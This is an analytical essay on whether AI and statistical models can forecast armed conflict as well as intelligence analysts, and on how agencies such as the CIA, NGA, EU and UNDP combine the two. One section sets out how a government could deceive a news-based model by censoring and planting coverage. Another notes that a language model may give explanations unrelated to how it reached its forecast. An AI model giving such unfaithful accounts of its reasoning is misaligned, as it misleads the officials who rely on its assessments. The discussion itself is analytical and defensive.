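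The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, whereas most people expect experts to be overconfident. An underconfident analyst might give a 75 percent chance to events that happen 90 percent of the time. The analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more for policy, perhaps because they expected more blame for confident mistakes on them. Mandel and Barnes found that a simple mathematical correction to the stated probabilities removed much of the underconfidence. A formula can therefore be of modest use even in a unit where people forecast well.

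These results look very different from Tetlock's, but the two studies used different questions. The Canadian analysts forecast whatever their reports required, including many easy cases, and nobody made rival forecasts of the same events. Their very good score may therefore reflect skill or predictable events, and the study can't show whether a model that mostly forecast no change would also have done well. It does show that at least one group of professional analysts produced numbers a government could rely on, so Tetlock's results don't justify assuming that analysts in general are little better than chance.

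The case for models therefore depends on two comparisons. AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, and superforecasters did at least as well as analysts with security clearances, so AI systems should do at least as well as those analysts. The first comparison mostly concerns questions other than war, and the second is more than ten years old and partly reflects how the forecasts were combined. An intelligence agency could test this directly by having its analysts and an AI system forecast the same events on the same day. It could also run the system again with the analysts' classified information, to find out how much of any gap came from that information and how much from the analysts.

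## The case that a forecast is only part of intelligence analysis

Some people argue that even a model whose probabilities were better than every analyst's would take over only a small part of the analysts' work. In their view, an assessment has to cover what is happening and why, what an adversary intends, what would change the outcome and how good the sources are, while a probability gives only the likelihood of a stated event. If both premises are true, a model that produces only probabilities can't be a complete tool for analysis, however accurate it becomes.

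### What an American assessment must contain

The United States publishes the rules that its intelligence analysts have to follow in Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. The directive's text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists nine standards of "tradecraft", or professional method. The first version dates from 2007, and the director approved the latest revision in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The table applies the nine standards to Kessara, the invented country that a model gave a 6 percent chance of conflict this year.

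| Standard | What a report on Kessara would need | What the 6 percent forecast supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources and how good they are | A note that the claim about the militia's pay rests on one informant, who may be lying | A description of the model's data |
| Express and explain uncertainty | The likelihood of fighting, the analyst's confidence, and signs that would change either | The likelihood |
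| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | A statement that the army's loyalty is an assumption | Nothing |
| Analyse alternatives | The possibility that the governor only wants a seat in the cabinet | Nothing |
| Address what matters to the reader | The danger to the embassy, and openings for mediators | Nothing |
| Argue clearly and logically | Reasons that lead from the evidence to the conclusion | Nothing |
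| Explain any change from earlier judgements | Why the analyst is more worried than in the spring | The size of the change |
| Make accurate judgements | A claim clear enough to check | A number that people can check, across many forecasts |
| Use visual information where it helps | A map of the blocked roads | A map of risk |

The second standard separates likelihood from confidence, which is how good the analyst's grounds for the estimate are. Two analysts might both put the chance of fighting in Kessara at 6 percent, one after years of reliable reporting from the north and the other because almost no news comes from there. One new report could change the second analyst's estimate a lot. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids analysts to give a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

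The directive also defines words such as "unlikely", which would have prevented the confusion among Sherman Kent's colleagues over "a serious possibility". "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent. If the estimate for Kessara tripled from 6 to 18 percent, the model's number would show the increase, but an analyst using the approved words would write "very unlikely" both times.

The first premise holds in a moderate form. An intelligence service has to be able to answer these questions when a minister asks them, but not every report has to. The directive requires agencies to apply the standards in a way that suits each report's purpose, and a ministry choosing ten countries to discuss next month doesn't need eight pages on each. The directive also has no separate standard for an adversary's intentions, although an analyst could hardly analyse alternatives in Kessara without discussing what the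 governor wants.

Even if intelligence analysis has to answer questions that a forecast doesn't, analysts may not answer them well. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. According to the CIA (2026), they failed to meet analytic standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected the 19 from hundreds written over the past decade, and an internal CIA review agreed. Presidents appoint the board's members, so the selection may reflect the reviewers' politics as well as the analysts' failings.

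The second premise is true of a number on its own, but less true of the systems that produce numbers. The VIEWS team regularly publishes checks of its model's accuracy, and its monthly updates show how a forecast has changed. The team also fits simpler models to the main model's output to find out which predictors matter most. A reader can therefore learn something about the evidence behind the 6 percent figure, but not whether the governor is bluffing.

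### Secrets and mysteries

People who write about intelligence divide unanswered questions into secrets and mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody is hiding, such as how many rifles the governor has bought. An informant, an intercepted call or a satellite image can reveal it. A mystery has no answer yet because it depends on decisions people haven't made. For example, the governor himself may not know whether he will fight if his candidate loses in September.

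A large part of an intelligence service's job is to find out secrets. In *AI and expertise*, an essay the CIA published under a pen name, Martin describes intelligence as something decision-makers delegate because they can't sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. A model trained on news reports and public death counts can't reveal those secrets. It may detect their consequences, but usually only after fighting has started.

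This case is weaker for mysteries, such as a decision that a leader has not yet taken. No informant can report that decision, so an honest answer has to be a probability, and a minister should get it from whoever forecasts best. Many of the most important questions are partly secret and partly mystery. An invasion plan can sit in a safe for months while the leader decides whether to use it. A spy who photographs the plan has uncovered a secret, but the minister still needs someone to estimate how likely the leader is to invade.

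### Deceiving a model

Directive 203 tells analysts to consider "possible denial and deception" when they judge a source. Denial means hiding true information, and deception means planting false information. A government can use both to distort the news reports that conflict models depend on.

Suppose Kessara's president plans to attack the governor's militia and knows that foreign ministries watch a model that uses news coverage. Like the model behind Conflictforecast.org, it gives each month's news 80 percent of the weight of the following month's. In March the president's officials start censoring reports from the north and fill the papers with articles about roads and harvests. If the amount of coverage stays the same, the censored months make up 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent, of the weighted news after six months. Coders also record few of the deaths in early skirmishes, because no newspaper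 reports them. Foreign newspapers would be harder to control, but they also need reporters who can reach the north.

This example illustrates a weakness and does not describe a real attack. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think-tank, says that identifying data that somebody has hidden, poisoned or corrupted is a critical technical challenge.

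Deception has always worked on people too, but an analyst who reads Kessara's papers every day might wonder why the northern ones had stopped printing crime news, whereas a random forest would detect only a fall in coverage of violence. A language model could detect the missing crime news if it were given the papers, but a system that searches the open web will also find whatever the president's officials have put there.

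### Predictors and causes

A minister who hears that Kessara's risk has risen will probably ask what to do about it. A forecasting model is poorly suited to that question because its predictors only have to correlate with conflict. To prevent a war, a government needs to find something it can change that affects conflict.

Past violence is the best predictor of conflict, but ViEWS's developers concluded that it has limited power to explain why conflict happens. *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022) reports that the place, time and intensity of past conflict accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the ViEWS model's predictions. Fighting does lead to more fighting, because it spreads weapons, drives out people and money, and weakens the state. But past violence also stands in for older causes, and governments can't undo it.

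Infant mortality is another important predictor in the model. A vaccination campaign that halved it in Kessara would probably lower the model's estimate of risk, but the governor's militia might be just as ready to fight as before.

Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work showing that variables identified as causes of conflict often add little to a forecast. Changes in commodity prices, for example, are central to economists' research on why wars start but hardly help to predict outbreaks. A real cause may add little because its effect is small or because past violence already reflects it.

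Some decisions don't require knowing what causes a conflict. An aid agency choosing where to store tents needs only a good prediction of where people are likely to flee. The objection applies to a government that wants to stop the fighting and treats the model's list of predictors as a list of remedies.

### Raleigh's objections

Clionadh Raleigh, the founder of ACLED, wrote in its newsletter in April 2025 that people in her field should "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". She thinks they can monitor, diagnose, warn and respond well, and should concentrate on those tasks.

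Her first objection is that nobody has ever predicted anything surprising about conflict. She wrote that no model could improve on a casual observer's guess that India and Pakistan would fight soon. Planners would get more from knowing where India was likely to attack, how, and what level of counter-attack would be enough. She also objects that modellers have let new methods replace knowledge about conflict. She calls trying to get the timing right "a fool's errand", and points out that for almost 30 years people regularly predicted that Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe was about to die or lose power. Her last objection is that organisations have a motive to talk about conflict in five or 30 years, because it lets them avoid questions about why they don't know what will happen next week.

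Raleigh tests people who predict conflict with two questions, "What causes conflict?" and "Is the US going to attack Iran?" She says that answering either depends on an analyst's "fundamentals", or what the analyst thinks drives violence, and that models have none. Her own fundamentals are mostly about how armed groups operate. She would ask whether someone important has just lost their job, which politicians have links to militias, who is making the decisions, whether a group can carry out its plans, and which local leaders might change sides.

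India struck Pakistan on 7 May 2025, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. The first attack fits her view that an informed observer could see such attacks coming. But "they will fight soon" is also a forecast, although it has no probability or deadline. Nobody can count how often casual observers have made such predictions and been wrong, as they were about Mugabe for decades.

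Raleigh's position is narrower than her opening suggests. She criticises long-range prediction, especially of new wars. Her own organisation, ACLED, runs a short-range forecasting model called CAST, which she counts as warning. ACLED's main business is monitoring, the activity she recommends.

Raleigh also disagrees with part of the first premise. She doesn't think "why" is an important question, because the usual answers are either much too large, such as ideology, or much too small, such as an individual's grievances. She wants to know who can do what, and what stands in their way. So even people who agree that a probability isn't enough disagree about what else an assessment needs.

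### Scarce data and individual leaders

Balakrishnan and her co-authors reached a similar conclusion from interviews with officials, academics and companies. In work published in April 2025, they reported finding no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, and they named two main obstacles.

Data on conflict are scarce and inconsistent. Weather forecasters can draw on a great deal of knowledge about ordinary storms even when predicting a cyclone, but wars are rarer and less alike. Most collections of conflict data have dozens or hundreds of cases at best, while a general model of conflict would ideally have tens of thousands, with details of the conditions, triggers and tipping points in each. Researchers have also collected very little data on what keeps a country stable after a crisis, so a model learns much more about wars that happened than about wars that people avoided.

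The other obstacle is that crises can depend on one person. A leader may act on impulse or take an unexpected opportunity, and even very good secret intelligence may not reveal what he intends. The person may also be someone no intelligence service would think to watch, such as the report's example of the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring. A model might have identified Tunisia as volatile, but it could not have predicted the day the uprising would start.

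Human analysts face both obstacles too, and none of them was watching the fruit seller. The first obstacle is now less severe for training, because language models learn from histories, speeches and news as well as from tables of past wars. It is still just as severe for live tests, which have to wait for new wars to start. Since the report came out, the best AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on other kinds of question.

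The report recommends that analysts treat a model's output as one piece of data to compare with others, not as finished intelligence. According to the report, AI is likely to be most useful for tracking signs of risk and working out what might follow a shock, particularly in places that intelligence services usually neglect.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows how these questions differ in practice. In early December 2021, US officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly as soon as early 2022. Commercial satellites could photograph the troops near the border, but learning about the plan required secret intelligence. From these sources, governments learned the size of the force, where it was gathering and roughly when it would be ready.

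Many Western officials didn't believe that Russia would invade Ukraine. In an article on a Tufts University website, the defence analyst Konrad Muzyka attributed this to a psychological barrier. After eight years of fighting in eastern Ukraine, people thought that Russia wouldn't invade a sovereign country in the 21st century and that its military build-up was a bluff.

Some experts had a more careful argument that Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine. According to *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what they wrote that winter, most reasoned that an invasion would foreseeably do enormous damage to Russia, its people and its government. This reasoning assumed that Vladimir Putin was well informed, which he was not. The survey finds that the experts made too little allowance for the Russian government's growing willingness to take risks and for how poorly it understood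 Ukrainian and Western views.

Public statistical models contributed little to predicting Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. ViEWS still covered only Africa and the Middle East in May 2022, according to its *Forecasting fatalities* (2022). That was a reasonable choice for a small team, since about 90 percent of the world's conflict deaths in the previous 20 years had occurred there. An earlier PRIO model had indicated a higher risk in eastern Ukraine for 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), but war had started there in 2014. Models of this type learned mostly from civil wars, and *Catching the trigger*, a study by the Dutch think-tank HCSS, notes that their successes had not extended to wars between states. Balakrishnan's report mentions that one company's AI, from Rhombus Power, reportedly predicted the invasion, but a single success is weak evidence.

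A crowd of human forecasters did much better. On Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) page, the combined probability that Russia would invade that year rose as follows:

| Date | Probability of invasion |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% |
| 12 February 2022 | 65% |
| 19 February 2022 | 75% |
| 22 February 2022 | 89% |

An official who trusted these numbers would have been better prepared than one who trusted the experts' reasoning about costs. But Metaculus forecasters could read about the American intelligence in the newspapers, which probably caused some of the rise. The numbers therefore don't show how well the crowd would have done if the plan had stayed secret.

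Governments also needed to know how long Ukraine would hold out. Davlikanova and Kompantseva (2022) argue that the West could respond properly only if it correctly estimated both the likelihood of an invasion and Ukraine's will and ability to resist. According to Veridica's review of failed predictions about the war, *Kyiv will fall within 72 hours!* (2026), many prewar assessments assumed that Ukraine could not withstand a large-scale attack. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told the Senate in March 2022 that he had misjudged the Ukrainians' will to fight. This error had practical consequences, because a government that expected Kyiv to fall in three days had little reason to send weapons it thought Russia would capture.

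The Ukrainian case supports the first premise, because even a perfect forecast of the invasion would not have told governments what would happen next, which they badly needed to know. It reflects less well on the analysts, since some who were right about the invasion were wrong about what would follow. It also weakens the second premise, because somebody could have asked forecasters for the probability that Russian troops would hold Kyiv on 1 April. A set of well-chosen probabilities can cover much more of an assessment than a single one, provided that someone thinks of the right questions in time.

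### AI systems that write the rest of the assessment

The argument so far has mostly been about statistical models. Supporters of AI can accept nearly all of it and reply that it shows the limits of an older type of model. A random forest can't explain the governor's motives, but a language model can read every available report on him, write eight pages about his quarrel with the president, list three other explanations for the roadblocks and identify which signs would distinguish between them. An AI agent, a language model that can carry out a task over many steps, can also search for missing evidence and revise the draft.

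*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) followed how language models reasoned about a conflict involving Iran as it unfolded. When asked whether it would become a global war, which they generally took to mean direct fighting between great powers, none of the models predicted that it would. They described ways this could still happen by accident, such as a stray missile that brought in an alliance, and discussed the effects on energy markets and supply chains. These answers cover several of Directive 203's requirements, including alternatives and implications. Because the question had no agreed right answer, the study shows that language models can write these parts of an assessment but not that what they write is correct.

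AI might even meet some of the standards better than people do. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* points out that a finished report usually leaves out the hypotheses and source biases that the analyst considered. Analysts could use AI tools to carry out and record every step, then hand over a searchable log instead of a short summary. The minister's staff could then look up why the analyst had discounted the informant who was paid by the militia.

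But a written explanation is harder to check than a forecast. A language model can give a forecast of 6 percent and then write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached that number. People also invent reasons afterwards, but a supervisor can question an analyst who has followed Kessara for ten years and find out what the analyst knows. Balakrishnan and her co-authors expect that agencies will always need people to validate information and know where it came from.

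In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) worries that AI-written assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Junior analysts may also learn less if they talk less with their mentors, and analysts who use the same tools may converge on the most common interpretation. Pfaff wants agencies to mark which parts of a report came from AI, record the prompts, use several different models, and keep logs so that investigators can trace mistakes. She also argues that AI can't think, and adds that a language model, when asked, will generate text stating that it can't produce new knowledge. This is poor evidence, because a model's description of itself largely depends on how it was trained to answer such questions.

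Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital tools which reward speed and readability can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees more danger in failing to adapt. He warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without radical change, American intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

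Directive 203 already requires each agency to evaluate its reports against the standards, and agencies can use these evaluations to find out how complete AI-written analysis is. Evaluators could grade a mixture of reports by analysts and AI systems without knowing which were which. They would have to check the sources as well as the prose, because a language model can easily produce a well-organised section on alternatives that contains nothing useful.

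### What intelligence agencies say about using AI

American agencies have started to use AI for written analysis without waiting for such a comparison. By May 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, was starting to train commercial models on its own past reports, according to its then director, Frank Whitworth (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). In June he said that the NGA was circulating intelligence that "has not been touched by human hands" (Breaking Defense, *‘No human hands’*). Each such product carries a label showing readers, who may include the president, whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the result or both.

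The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement. Outsiders can't compare the report with the directive's standards unless the CIA releases it.

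Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. He insisted that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with AI helping to draft key judgements, which are the main conclusions of an intelligence report. Drafting them involves a good deal of the thinking, even if an analyst later changes the wording.

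CIA director John Ratcliffe has said that the agency can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Whitworth was more cautious about where to use AI without supervision, and named targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as areas where a person may still need to check the model's work.

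## The case for dividing the work between models and analysts

Most institutions that run conflict models think that models and analysts miss different things, so each should do the part of the work it does better. A model can cover every province, apply the same rules each month and take account of how rarely wars start. But if Kessara's president sacked the head of the army, a model that runs once a year on income and corruption figures would miss it, while an analyst could revise an estimate the day after hearing the news.

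Sweijs and Teer (2022), in *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, reviewed eleven systems with British government funding. They recommend combining statistical and qualitative methods so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, drew a similar lesson from a panel of UN and civil society staff in 2026. An analyst with local contacts may notice tensions that have not yet appeared in any dataset.

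This argument depends on models and analysts making different mistakes, but they make some of the same ones. In *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, an analysis of the EU's system, Bressan (2024) points out that current models grew out of research on the conflicts that worried Western policymakers and scholars in the 1990s and 2000s. They are good at detecting civil wars in poor and unequal countries with a history of violence. Analysts who learned from the same research may look for the same signs. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, public models contributed little and many experts thought an invasion unlikely, so combining the two would not have helped much.

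### Who has the last word

An organisation can divide the work in at least four ways, which differ in who makes the final decision. The table applies each to Kessara, assuming that the model's estimate of the chance of conflict is 6 percent and the analyst's is 20 percent.

| Arrangement | What happens | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The model ranks all countries and analysts study the top 20 | Analysts for countries on the list, the model for the rest |
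| Second opinion | The analyst writes down 20 percent, then sees the model's 6 percent and may revise | The analyst |
| Average | A formula combines the two forecasts and the minister gets 13 percent | The formula |
| Veto | The minister gets 6 percent unless the analyst rejects it | The analyst, but the model's number stands if the analyst does nothing |

A model's shortlist saves a lot of time, because analysts look closely at 20 countries instead of 190. But if the model wrongly ranks a country 64th, nobody studies that country or discovers the mistake. An organisation can reduce this risk by letting analysts add countries to the list.

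A second opinion is more useful if the analyst records a forecast before seeing the model's. An analyst who sees the model's 6 percent first will probably stay close to it. Recording the analyst's forecast beforehand gives the ministry two separate forecasts, and it can later score both.

Averaging works best when the two forecasts go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that the analyst and the model are each typically *s* percentage points away from the right probability, and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

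*s* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If *s* is 10 points and the errors are unrelated, so that *r* is 0, the average is typically about 7 points off. If *r* is 0.8, perhaps because the model and the analyst relied on the same newspapers, the average is about 9.5 points off, barely better than either forecast alone. A simple average can also give too little weight to good information. If the analyst said 20 percent after learning that the governor had bought mortars, the right answer is probably closer to 20 than to 13.

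A veto requires the least work from analysts because they act only when they disagree with a forecast, but this also makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. Deciding who may change forecasts does not settle whether the changes make them more accurate.

### From a risk ranking to an action plan

The EU's early warning system, which dates from 2014, mainly uses the shortlist arrangement. The European Commission's *Updated toolset for EU Conflict Analysis and Conflict Early Warning* (2023) sets out the current procedure.

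The EU begins with the ranking from its risk model, the Global Conflict Risk Index (GCRI). One version used 22 variables, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index*. Countries already at war, such as Yemen, rank highest. The EU looks for priorities in the top three risk categories, which extend down to "moderate-low", so the model probably rules out few countries that anyone would worry about.

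The Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), then propose up to 20 countries or regions. They add intelligence assessments, ACLED's data and "horizon scanning" notes, in which staff use media monitoring and expert briefings to look about six months ahead. Bressan explains that these sources are meant to fill a gap, because the index can't take account of very recent events, such as a new military alliance. Officials also consider whether the EU has interests and influence in a country and whether it could do anything useful there. They normally leave out countries that the EU has analysed in the past three years.

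Other departments comment in writing, and a meeting of directors chooses up to ten priorities. Senior managers approve the choice, and the EEAS informs the member states. Departments can ask for up to five more during the year, for example before a risky election. Kessara could become a priority this way even if the index ranked it low.

Officials then choose a type of analysis. For a country where violence is possible but not imminent, they assess risks in ten fields, including the rule of law, relations between groups, climate and the economy. For an acute risk or a war in progress, they study who is involved, what is driving the conflict and how it might develop. They can also analyse a whole region.

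The EU's delegation in the country, which works much like an embassy, carries out the analysis with officials from Brussels. They hold workshops and interviews, and member states' embassies can take part. Outside experts may help, partly by listing what the EU and its members are already doing there. In Kessara, someone at these meetings could explain why the governor and the president had fallen out, which nobody could learn from a risk score.

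The delegation uses the results to draft an action plan. The plan describes the conflict or the risk of one, ranks its causes and identifies how EU activities might make matters worse. It also recommends what to do in the short, medium and long term. Officials from several departments approve the plan, and member states discuss it in the Council's working groups. The EU then monitors the country, and two years after the plan the delegation reports on progress on the recommendations. The EEAS's *Conflict Prevention* (2024) counts 70 reports from 2020 to 2024.

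The model mainly influences the choice of countries, and even there directors make the final decision. HCSS's *Conflict Early Warning Systems Annex* (2022) notes that the EU explicitly says predicting conflict is not the system's goal. That is reasonable, because the EU can't always help in the country where war is most likely. But it also makes the experts' contribution hard to evaluate, because the directors aren't trying to pick the ten most dangerous countries. The EU also doesn't publish its choices, so outsiders can't check whether the final list was better than the index's ranking.

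The ranking seems to affect the discussion. According to Bressan, EU analysts consider it a largely objective basis for arguing for prevention, and the system has helped make decisions less dependent on the day's headlines. The five extra places the EU added in 2023 let officials respond to new dangers but also give headlines more influence.

Bressan is more worried about how the EU combines the index with expert opinion. The index produces numbers, but experts rarely have to express their views in standard terms, so a persuasive expert may have more influence than good evidence. Bressan wants experts to state probabilities too. Some analysts object that all that matters is whether something is more likely than not. That can't be right for a country like Kessara, where a rise in the risk of war from 6 to 30 percent would matter a great deal even though peace would still be more likely.

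### Germany and the UN Development Programme

Germany's Center for Crisis Early Warning, part of the armed forces' university in Munich, brings modellers together with officials from the foreign and defence ministries. The university is also building a "prediction hub" for the defence ministry, according to The Economist. The hub will analyse images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras, partly to see how protesters gather and disperse.

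The Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025) reports on a conference that the center and the Foreign Office held in Berlin that September. Participants largely shared the EU's view that models could make decisions better and faster if they fitted into an organisation's routines, but couldn't replace human judgement or accountability. A seminar on cyber threats illustrated why human judgement is needed. So few cyber incidents are recorded that a jump in the numbers may mean nothing, and interpreting it takes someone who knows the field.

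The German report offers principles rather than steps like those in the EU's document. It doesn't limit the number of cases that analysts study at once, and it has no rule for handling disagreements between an analyst and a model. The missing rule matters more, because people can agree that models should "support" judgement without agreeing on whether the minister should get the analyst's forecast or the model's.

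The UN Development Programme (UNDP) divides the work by type of case. Corrado Scognamillo, of its crisis-risk unit in New York, told The Economist that his team finds just three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only where violence is already under way. He considers all models unreliable for new conflicts, because the data often miss what triggers a crisis. Growing inequality, for instance, may matter less than a change in how people see it.

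*Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (2024), a commentary on civil wars, differs from UNDP's approach in suggesting that models be used to help identify unexpected conflicts. Scognamillo's view is based on one team's experience, and The Economist gives no figures to support it. If he is right, though, a model is least reliable for the countries that a shortlist is most likely to miss. Analysts rarely need a model to know that a war has started, but it may still help them estimate how much worse the war will get.

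### Adding forecasts to the methods analysts already use

In their May 2026 RAND paper, Stebbins and colleagues want to fit forecasting into the "structured analytic techniques" that American intelligence analysts already know. These are step-by-step methods that organise an analyst's thinking so that mistakes and hidden assumptions are easier to spot. In scenario planning, analysts describe several ways events could develop. In red-team analysis, their colleagues play the adversary or try to prove them wrong. Forecasting would add carefully worded questions and numerical probabilities, and analysts would still make the final judgement.

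In an invented example, analysts covering Kessara write a scenario in June in which the governor is secretly preparing to fight if his candidate loses the election. They give it a 10 percent chance of being true. To help find out, they decide to watch whether his militia openly recruits by the end of July. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, RAND's planning method, similarly concentrates on factors that are both important and uncertain, because learning about them is most useful.

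Forecasters estimate a 60 percent chance of open recruitment if the governor is preparing to fight, and 10 percent if he isn't. If the militia does recruit, the probability that he is preparing to fight rises from 10 to 40 percent:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.40

If July passes without any recruitment, the same calculation lowers the probability to about 5 percent.

A red team now plays the governor. It points out that he would want to hide his plans, and could do so by hiring the men as road workers. The forecasters agree, and lower their estimate of the chance that he would recruit openly if he were preparing to fight, from 60 to 30 percent. A quiet July now lowers the probability only to about 8 percent. The red team hasn't made a forecast of its own, but it has shown the analysts that a quiet month is less reassuring than they had thought.

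Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) write in *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that American agencies struggled to bring crowd forecasts into their reports systematically. RAND's proposal may meet less resistance, since it doesn't ask analysts to give up their methods. However, analysts can easily ignore a forecast that is only added to a report they would have written anyway.

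### A combined system in Afghanistan

Many institutions support combining models with human judgement, but there is much less evidence that the combination is more accurate. *Advancing early warning mechanisms* (Aras and Westlake, 2025) describes a UN pilot project that forecast how vulnerable each Afghan province would be a year later. Nobody had recorded the provinces' past vulnerability, so an ordinary machine-learning model would have had no outcomes to learn from.

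UN experts first defined four types of vulnerability (economic, financial, environmental and essential-service) and chose indicators for each. The team then trained 98 models, one for each indicator, on only three years of data. It combined the forecasts into a score for each province, from low to critical, giving each type equal weight.

The study reports an accuracy of 70 to 80 percent. The team counted an indicator's forecasts as accurate if their average error was below a cut-off, so this figure is not the share of provinces the system got right. Overall accuracy was 80 percent with a cut-off of 30 percent, and 60 percent with a cut-off of 10 percent. With the 10 percent cut-off, accuracy was 87 percent for environmental vulnerability but only 29 percent for financial vulnerability.

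This study does not show that blending human judgement with machine learning makes forecasts more accurate, although *Data for peace*, an editorial by Liiv, Verhulst and colleagues about a collection that includes the study, says it does. The study does not compare its forecasts with those of experts working alone, or with last year's figures, which might do well for indicators that change slowly. Aras and Westlake do report that a standard machine-learning approach produced no meaningful results, so the experts' work was probably necessary. But the experts' job was to define what to forecast, not to correct a model's forecasts, and the project forecast vulnerability rather than violence.

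### Why officials make little use of AI

Models and analysts can share the work only if analysts use the models. In March 2025, the EU held a workshop in Brussels on conflict early warning and surveyed the participating policymakers. Schvitz and colleagues report that most respondents regularly used quantitative data, but few used AI tools. The main barriers were limited access to data and tools, too little training, and doubts about the quality of the data. Policymakers also said they were short of time and found the tools hard to use. They wanted tools that would feed automatically into their reports and briefings.

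The people surveyed had chosen to attend a workshop on data and conflict, so their colleagues probably used AI even less. The survey is also more than a year old, and AI tools have since become much better and more common.

Other speakers at the workshop described problems that easier software wouldn't solve. One said that policymakers had paid little attention to early forecasts from random forest models. Panellists said that some decision-makers trusted intelligence collected by people more, and that a forecast alone left out what officials needed to know next, such as who was fighting and how many people were affected. Participants suggested employing "data translators" to explain a model's results to the people using them.

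Workshop participants also discussed chatbots that would let officials question a model in ordinary language. These could help a desk officer with no training in statistics get an answer, but could also make it easier to accept that answer without knowing what data it came from.

### When human oversight is a formality

An analyst who lacks the time, data or standing to disagree with a model will approve almost anything it produces. The minister will then think that a model and an expert independently reached the same conclusion, when the expert only approved the model's. This is the main objection to dividing the work, and it applies especially to the veto, because the model's number stands if the analyst does nothing.

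The simplest problem is that analysts may not have enough time to check a model's warnings. Suppose a model flags 20 provinces a week and checking one properly takes three hours. An analyst with ten hours for the job can spend only half an hour on each. Organisations may also adopt models because they are losing analysts. *Raven Sentry*, an account of an American warning model in Afghanistan, describes how intelligence officers there were looking in 2019 for ways to follow events with fewer staff. If an organisation uses a model to replace analysts, those who remain may have no more time to check its results than before.

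Analysts also need to understand the data well enough to challenge a forecast. Many desk officers have little training in data, according to the panellists in Brussels, so they may not be able to tell whether a high score reflects new fighting or a change in how coders count deaths. Junior analysts may also have reason to accept a forecast they doubt, because they may be blamed for rejecting a correct one but can blame the model if they accept a wrong one. Bressan warns that teams of similar people who aren't used to open disagreement tend to reinforce each other's biases.

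Supporters can reply that these are faults in a procedure, which an organisation can redesign. It can limit the number of cases to what its staff have time to study, as the EU does with its ten priorities and five extra places. It can have analysts write down their own probability before they see the model's. It can require them to give reasons for accepting a forecast as well as for rejecting one, so that agreeing isn't easier. Bressan adds that allowing analysts to bypass their superiors at the right moment has been important to successful warnings within the EEAS.

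An organisation can also test whether its oversight works by occasionally giving analysts a forecast with a deliberate error, such as the wrong number of deaths for a province, and counting how often they notice before it corrects the error. It could also record how often analysts disagreed with the model and who was right. The EU's procedure gives analysts time and brings in people who know the country, but it doesn't ask them for probabilities. Without those, the EU can't measure how far its experts disagree with the index or learn which experts to trust.

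## Whether models can foresee war in a country at peace

Forecasting models do best in countries where people are already fighting and worst in countries that have been at peace for years. Governments that want to prevent wars, and not just limit them, need warnings about the peaceful countries. A high accuracy score across all countries is therefore a poor guide to whether a model would help with a place like Kessara.

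### The conflict trap

Countries that have just stopped fighting often start again, a pattern researchers call the conflict trap. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) gives many reasons for it, drawn from earlier research. Weapons stay in circulation, former fighters struggle to return to civilian life, and some people have learned to profit from violence. The state has debts, ruined roads and less power to keep order. Violence also spreads to neighbouring areas, partly because armed groups get help from people of the same ethnicity across the border.

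In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, the economists Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured the conflict trap using monthly records for about 190 countries from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). They counted an onset whenever organised violence killed at least one person after a month without such deaths. The chance of an onset was close to 40 percent a month just after fighting stopped, and about 0.2 percent a month after ten years without a death.

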